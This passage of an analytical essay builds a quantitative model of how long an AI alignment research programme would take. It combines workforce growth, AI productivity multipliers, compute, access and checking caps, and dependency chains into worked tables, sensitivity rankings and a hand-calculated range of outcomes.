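The extra year is just enough to complete the example's programme, which needs 2.45 years for the parallel work and has 2.5. The last row uses section 1's range for the required effort, 500 to 50,000 researcher-years, and leaves out the chain.

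The year helps most with work that takes a fixed amount of calendar time. Training novices, which was useless without it, becomes worthwhile, and the chain recovers a third of its length. The year also lets outsiders wait for an open-weight model that shows the fault they want to study, and gives experts time to read an argument and disagree about it. Reassigned staff gain proportionally less because they are useful almost immediately.

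Slowing capabilities progress to its old pace would help more than the one-year stop. If companies used AI to speed up only their alignment research, the deadline would return to December 2029. The field would then complete about 6,480 researcher-years, and the 2.25-year chain would finish nine months before the deadline.

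## Combine the factors and see which one dominates

Sections 2 to 9 each corrected one part of the first sum, and section 10 moved the deadline. Together, the corrections give one date when the field will have done enough researcher-years of work and another when the longest chain of dependent steps will end. The programme finishes on the later date.

### The combined calculation

finish = the later of T_work and T_chain

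T_work is the time at which the field's total output reaches W, the required effort. At any moment,

output = the smallest of m × N₀ × (N ÷ N₀)^λ, the compute cap, the access cap and the checking cap

T_chain = thinking ÷ s + waiting + delays

Here N is the current workforce, N₀ the workforce at the start, m the AI multiplier and λ the exponent for diminishing returns. AI divides the chain's thinking time by s but doesn't shorten its waiting time, and "delays" covers steps such as waiting for a company's permission. If the other work can't begin until the chain ends, the total is the sum of the two times instead of the longer one.

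Each cap is a number of researcher-years a year:

- The compute cap is the output that the available chips can support. That is 800 a year in the example if newcomers have no chips to work with. If people can partly make up for missing chips, the Cobb-Douglas formula from section 5 should replace the cap.
- The access cap matters when the share of the work that needs closed models is larger than the share of people who can use them. About 110 of the 800 work at the three big companies. If a fifth of the programme needed their access, those 110 and their recruits would take 5.3 years over it, while everyone else finished in 3.9.
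- The checking cap is the number of people, times the agent-hours that one hour of checking covers, times the researcher-hours of useful work in an agent-hour. With section 9's guesses of 20 and 0.25, a researcher who does nothing but check gets 5 researcher-years of agents' work through in a year.

In pseudocode, with one pass of the loop for each month:

```
people = N0;  done = 0;  month = 0
while done < W:
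    output = m(month) * N0 * (people / N0)^λ
    output = min(output, compute_cap, access_cap, checking_cap)
    done   = done + output / 12
    people = people * (1 + growth)^(1/12)
    month  = month + 1
chain  = 12 * (thinking / s + waiting + delays)
finish = start + max(month, chain)
```

The exponent λ matters much more once AI supplies most of the labour than while a field of people grows by a fifth each year. With a thousand times as many researchers, output rises 178-fold if λ is 0.75, the value that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses, and 32-fold if it is 0.5. Even 32-fold may be too high. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that research can absorb only so much labour at any given time. A robot factory can't double its productivity in ten minutes however many engineers arrive,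 because they have to find, install and test each improvement, probably over several rounds. He suggests measuring the limit by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for the same length of time. Nobody has a figure for alignment, so a run with a very large multiplier should be treated as a best case.

### The example in full

The table adds the corrections to the example one at a time. The compute row holds chips fixed and uses the Cobb-Douglas formula, and the access row adds an eighth to the required effort, as in section 6.

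| Correction | Years of work | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 ÷ 800 | 6.25 | March 2033 |
| Workforce grows 21% a year | 4.1 | January 2031 |
| Newcomers do half as much in their first year | 4.4 | May 2031 |
| Diminishing returns, λ = 0.5 | 5.3 | March 2032 |
| Compute stays fixed | 5.7 | August 2032 |
| Limited access adds repeated work | 6.3 | April 2033 |
| AI tools double researchers' output | 4.6 | August 2031 |

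The chain is shorter than that. AI cuts its 18 months of thinking to 9, the 18 months of waiting don't change, and access adds 14.5 months, for a total of 41.5 months, or about 3.5 years. The programme therefore finishes in August 2031.

That is only seven months after the date from growth alone, because the later corrections nearly cancel, which is a coincidence of these inputs. With enough chips for everyone, the work would take 3.3 years instead of 4.6. The chain would then determine the finish date, and the programme would take 3.5 years.

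### What each deadline requires

For deadlines of one, three and ten years (December 2027, 2029 and 2036), we can leave out most of the corrections and calculate the AI multiplier needed to finish the example's 5,000 researcher-years in time. We assume each date already accounts for AI speeding up capabilities research. Without AI, the field completes 881 researcher-years in one year, so it needs a multiplier of 5,000 ÷ 881, or about 5.7. In three years it completes 3,238 and needs a multiplier of about 1.5. In ten years it completes about 24,000 and needs no AI multiplier.

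The chain takes 3 years, so meeting the one-year deadline would also require every step, including the waiting, to go three times faster. The three-year deadline leaves no slack.

A multiplier of 5.7 is also more than the checking cap allows. If all 881 researcher-years went into checking, and each was enough to check 5 researcher-years of agents' work, the total would be about 4,400 researcher-years of work, so the programme would fall short even if agents could do every task in it.

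AI could improve quickly during the programme. Suppose the multiplier starts at 2 and doubles every year. With a field growing 21%, the work done by time T is

2N₀(e^((r + ln 2)T) − 1) ÷ (r + ln 2)

where r is the continuous growth rate from section 2. The total reaches 5,000 after about 1.5 years, in June 2028. If only the extra output that AI provides doubles each year, so that the multiplier goes from 2 to 3 to 5, the work takes 1.75 years. The chain still takes 3 years in both cases.

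### One factor at a time

The base case in the next table has 800 researchers, 21% growth and no other corrections. Each of the other rows changes one thing.

| Change | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case, researcher-years | 881 | 3,238 | 24,000 |
| Growth of 50% from the start | 987 | 4,686 | 112,000 |
| Growth of 50% after a one-year training lag | 881 | 3,865 | 90,000 |
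| λ of 0.5 | 839 | 2,778 | 13,400 |
| AI multiplier of 2, or 1,600 people at the start | 1,763 | 6,476 | 48,000 |
| Compute caps output at today's level | 800 | 2,400 | 8,000 |
| Share of a 1.5-year chain completed | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| Share of a 3-year chain completed | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| Share of a 6-year chain completed | 17% | 50% | 100% |

The factors rank as follows. The ranking uses the lagged version of growth, since nobody can train new people instantly.

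| Rank | 1 year | 3 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Longest chain | Longest chain | Growth |
| 2 | AI multiplier or starting workforce | AI multiplier or starting workforce | AI multiplier or starting workforce |
| 3 | Compute | Compute | Compute |
| 4 | λ | Growth | λ |
| 5 | Growth | λ | Longest chain |

At one year, the chain and the number of researcher-years are nearly tied as the dominant factor. With a multiplier of 2, the field does 35% of the work and 33% of the chain. The chain ranks first because moving people in or using more AI adds researcher-years, but neither shortens a step that is waiting for a training run. At three years, today's tools probably supply the needed multiplier of 1.5, so meeting the date depends on whether the chain slips. The 14.5 months of access delays would be enough to miss it.

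Growth matters least at the shortest deadline and most at the longest. That makes no practical difference in the example, because every row reaches 5,000 researcher-years within ten years. It would matter a great deal if the required effort were 50,000, which is within the range section 1 considered. The base case would then finish half the work in ten years, a multiplier of 2 would fall just short, and 50% growth would finish easily even with the lag. Finishing that much work would take a multiplier of 57 by the one-year deadline and 15 by the three-year one. An error in the estimate of required effort can therefore matter more than any other row in the table.

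### Two factors together

Changing two factors at once shows when a different limit starts to set the date. The limit that sets each date is in brackets. The first three columns use growth alone, and the last also holds compute fixed.

| AI multiplier | 3-year chain | 1.5-year chain | 1-year chain | 1-year chain, fixed compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 years (work) | 4.1 (work) | 4.1 (work) | 4.9 (work) |
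| 2 | 3.0 (chain) | 2.5 (work) | 2.5 (work) | 3.7 (compute) |
| 3 | 3.0 (chain) | 1.8 (work) | 1.8 (work) | 3.1 (compute) |
| 6 | 3.0 (chain) | 1.5 (chain) | 1.0 (chain) | 2.3 (compute) |

Only one cell meets the one-year deadline, and it assumes a sixfold multiplier, a chain two-thirds shorter and enough chips for everyone. In the last column, each improvement in AI tools helps less than the one before. With fixed compute, researchers would have to become about 35 times as productive to finish in one year, or about 3.2 times as productive to finish in three.

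### Ranges instead of single numbers

Few of these inputs are known to within a factor of two, so a planner should give each one a range and run the calculation many times:

1. Choose a range for each input. For the required effort, treat every doubling as equally likely, as in section 1.
2. Draw one value from each range and run the pseudocode. Record the finish date and which limit set it. If the loop is still running after a hundred years, record that the programme never finished.
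3. Repeat several thousand times and sort the dates. The middle one is the median, and the dates a tenth of the way from each end give a reasonable range.
4. Draw a deadline in each run too, and count the share of runs that beat it.

A small version can be calculated by hand. Suppose the required effort is 1,250, 5,000 or 20,000 researcher-years, the AI multiplier is 1.4, 2 or 3, and the chain takes 1.5, 3 or 6 years. Suppose also that all 27 combinations are equally likely, with 800 researchers and 21% growth.

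| Time allowed | Combinations finished |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 0 of 27 |
| 2 years | 4 |
| 3 years | 10 |
| 5 years | 14 |
| 6 years | 21 |
| 8 years | 27 |

With the middle value of every input, the programme takes 3 years. Across all combinations of inputs, the median is 5 years, and the programme finishes within 3 years in only 37% of them. The median is longer because the programme ends only when both the work and the chain are finished, so a delay in either can push back the end date, and finishing one early doesn't help if the other is late. A plan built on middle values will therefore usually be too optimistic.

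In the same 27 cases, effort and the chain matter about equally, and the multiplier matters less. Six of the nine cases with the lowest effort finish within 3 years, and none of those with the highest effort do. Five of the nine cases with a 1.5-year chain finish in that time, and none with a 6-year chain do. Going from the lowest multiplier to the highest only raises the number that finish within 3 years from two to four.

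If alignment turns out to be hard, it probably needs both more researcher-years and a longer chain, so these two inputs should rise and fall together. Pairing low effort with the short chain, middle with middle, and high with long raises the chance of finishing within 3 years from 37% in the original 27 combinations to 56%. If the deadline is equally likely to be one, three or ten years away, the original combinations give a 46% chance of finishing in time.

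AI forecasts are also sensitive to their inputs. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Among other changes, he had shortened one doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and cut the length of task such an AI must handle from three years to one. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) said that disagreement over the shape of a single trend could lead to "vastly different predictions". Mowshowitz, in *AI #194*, points out that half of all events should happen later than a well-judged median, and he tells readers to be ready for a mostly normal 2029.

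### What people think matters most

People who disagree about priorities are often assuming different inputs.

| Priority | Inputs it needs |
|---|---|
| More people | Work that divides easily, recruits who need little training, a deadline at least three years away |
| Senior judgement | A large share of work that only a few people can do and AI can't |
| More calendar time | A chain longer than the time left |
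| AI labour | A multiplier well above 2, cheap checking, a chain that is mostly thinking |
| Compute or access | Work that has to use the largest or newest models |

On 30 November, 80,000 Hours published an article urging readers to "spend 2027 working on AI safety". This advice suits people who can contribute within months better than those who need a year of training first. If Naam is right that AI is much worse at real research than at benchmarks, the deadline is probably further away and the AI multiplier is probably lower. Both would make recruitment more valuable.

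David Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, thinks the main limit is turning vague worries into precise questions and deciding which ones matter. He doubts that AI can replace people at this within 18 months, and he wants the field to stop funding capacity for carrying out projects. *My overview of the AI alignment landscape*, an older survey, also found senior researchers' time much scarcer than juniors'. Suppose only 100 of the 800 researchers can do this work and it makes up a fifth of the programme. Even if their number grows 21% a year, they need 5.6 years, longer than the whole field needs for all the work in the base case. If those numbers are roughly right, Africa's advice is sound. If 300 people could do it, they would need 2.6 years, and the chain would determine the finish date.

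Whether AI labour reduces the value of today's human work depends on how the two combine. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* separates two possibilities. If AI output is added to human output, early human work becomes a small part of the total. If people have to direct and judge what AI does, better-informed people get more out of it, so human and AI contributions multiply. The 200 reassigned staff from section 3 add 150 researcher-years in the first year under the additive model, and about 850 under the multiplicative model with a multiplier of 5.7. The checking cap is a reason to believe the multiplicative model, at least for now. One commenter replied that better methods of overseeing AI would help more than supervisors' expertise, since the gains would spread to every problem. Such methods would also raise the checking cap.

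*We should try to automate AI safety work asap* argues for using AI labour because companies will automate capabilities research anyway, safety work is already neglected, and people will struggle to make superhuman systems safe without AI's help. It also calls telling a future AI to "do alignment research" a bad plan. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* lists ways automating alignment research could fail even if the AI were trustworthy and people could judge its work, including scarce data, tedious practical work, and too little time or investment. The formula has no separate terms for data or tedium, so a planner has to allow for them with a lower multiplier.

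The plan that demands the most from AI labour is to use a lead over rivals for alignment research at the last moment. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) considers this dangerous but wants companies to prepare it as a backup to a global pause. He considers leads of two and six months. If the field in the example had done nothing beforehand, it would need a multiplier of 12 to finish in six months and 37 to finish in two. After three years of work, it would need only 2.4 for six months or 7.3 for two, and the chain would already be complete. A last-minute surge therefore works much better after years of ordinary research than as a replacement for them.

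Alexander thinks a global pause, which he hopes would last decades, offers the best chance of survival. That view holds only if the chain is long, or if the required effort is so large that only a field that has grown for decades could supply it. In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, Herd and cousin_it (2026) started from different answers and ended up agreeing on a good deal. The formula gives one way to compare the two options. In the base case, delaying a three-year deadline by a month adds as much work as 39 extra researchers who are productive throughout. For a one-year deadline, it adds as much as 81. The delay also gives the chain another month, which extra researchers can't provide.

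The case for putting compute first assumes that experiments and researchers can't replace each other, as in Whitfill and Wu's model of near-frontier experiments. Some models of automated research leave out this question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) divides research into tasks that only people can do and tasks that AI can do, as section 8 does, but counts only the compute that runs the AI researchers. It acknowledges that experiments could also hold up progress. The case for putting access first is narrower, because it depends on results that have to be shown on closed models.

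### The errors that change the answer most

| Error | Effect in the example | Sign that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the chain | 1.4 years instead of 3, with 3,000 people | The date keeps moving earlier however many people join |
| Mixing two kinds of researcher-year | 6.25 years instead of 12.5 | Nobody can say how experienced the people behind the estimate were |
| Counting AI help twice | 2.5 years of work instead of 4.1 | The effort estimate came from a team that already used AI tools |
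| Using self-reported speed as the multiplier | 0.5 years of work instead of 2.5 | The figure came from a staff poll, like the 12 that The Indian Express reported at Anthropic |
| Applying the final multiplier to the whole period | 1.0 year of work instead of 1.5 | The multiplier is higher than anyone has measured so far |
| Counting recruits from the day of the decision | 4,686 researcher-years in three years instead of 3,865 | Output rises in the month someone announces a hiring plan |
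| Shortening the deadline twice | 1.5 years left instead of 3 | The forecast already assumes that AI speeds up AI research |
| Using only middle values | 3 years instead of a median of 5 | The answer is a single date |

The fifth error is easy to make when AI improves quickly. In the case where the multiplier starts at 2 and doubles every year, it reaches 5.7 by the time the work ends, but it averages only 3.6 over the period. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, the source of the scores in section 10, likewise says of its own tenfold threshold that cumulative progress matters more than when a speed-up passes a round number.

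The errors in the last two rows push the estimate in opposite directions, as do some of the others. An estimate can contain several of these errors and still give a plausible date, so each one is worth checking.

### A small theory programme

The ranking changes for a different kind of work. The introduction to Christiano's lectures in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) describes his research group's work as a theoretical backup plan in case today's alignment methods fail completely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a programme of this type needs 40 researcher-years, has 10 theorists and grows 21% a year, and that its longest chain takes 6 years, with 5 spent thinking and 1 spent waiting for reviewers to decide whether they believe the argument.

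The work alone would take 3 years, so the chain determines the finish date from the start. The table compares this case with the main example's base case.

| Change | Main example | Theory programme |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 years | 6.0 years |
| Twice as many people at the start | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Compute fixed at half of what people need | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| AI tools | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Chain's thinking goes twice as fast | 4.1 | 3.5 |
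| Chain's waiting halves | 4.1 | 5.5 |

The AI row assumes that tools double output in the main example, including the thinking in its chain, but make theorists only 1.25 times as fast (section 7). The changes that help the large programme most do little or nothing for the small one. The theorists would benefit most from whatever makes their leading person think faster. If good support doubled that person's speed, as Soares guessed it might, and AI tools helped too, the thinking would take 2 years and the whole programme 3, just in time for a December 2029 deadline. The programme could not meet a one-year deadline, because the reviewers alone take a year.

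Extra theorists can still raise the chance of success, as extra teams did in section 4. If pairs work on separate ideas that each have an independent 10% chance of being right, ten theorists have a 41% chance of success and twenty have a 65% chance.
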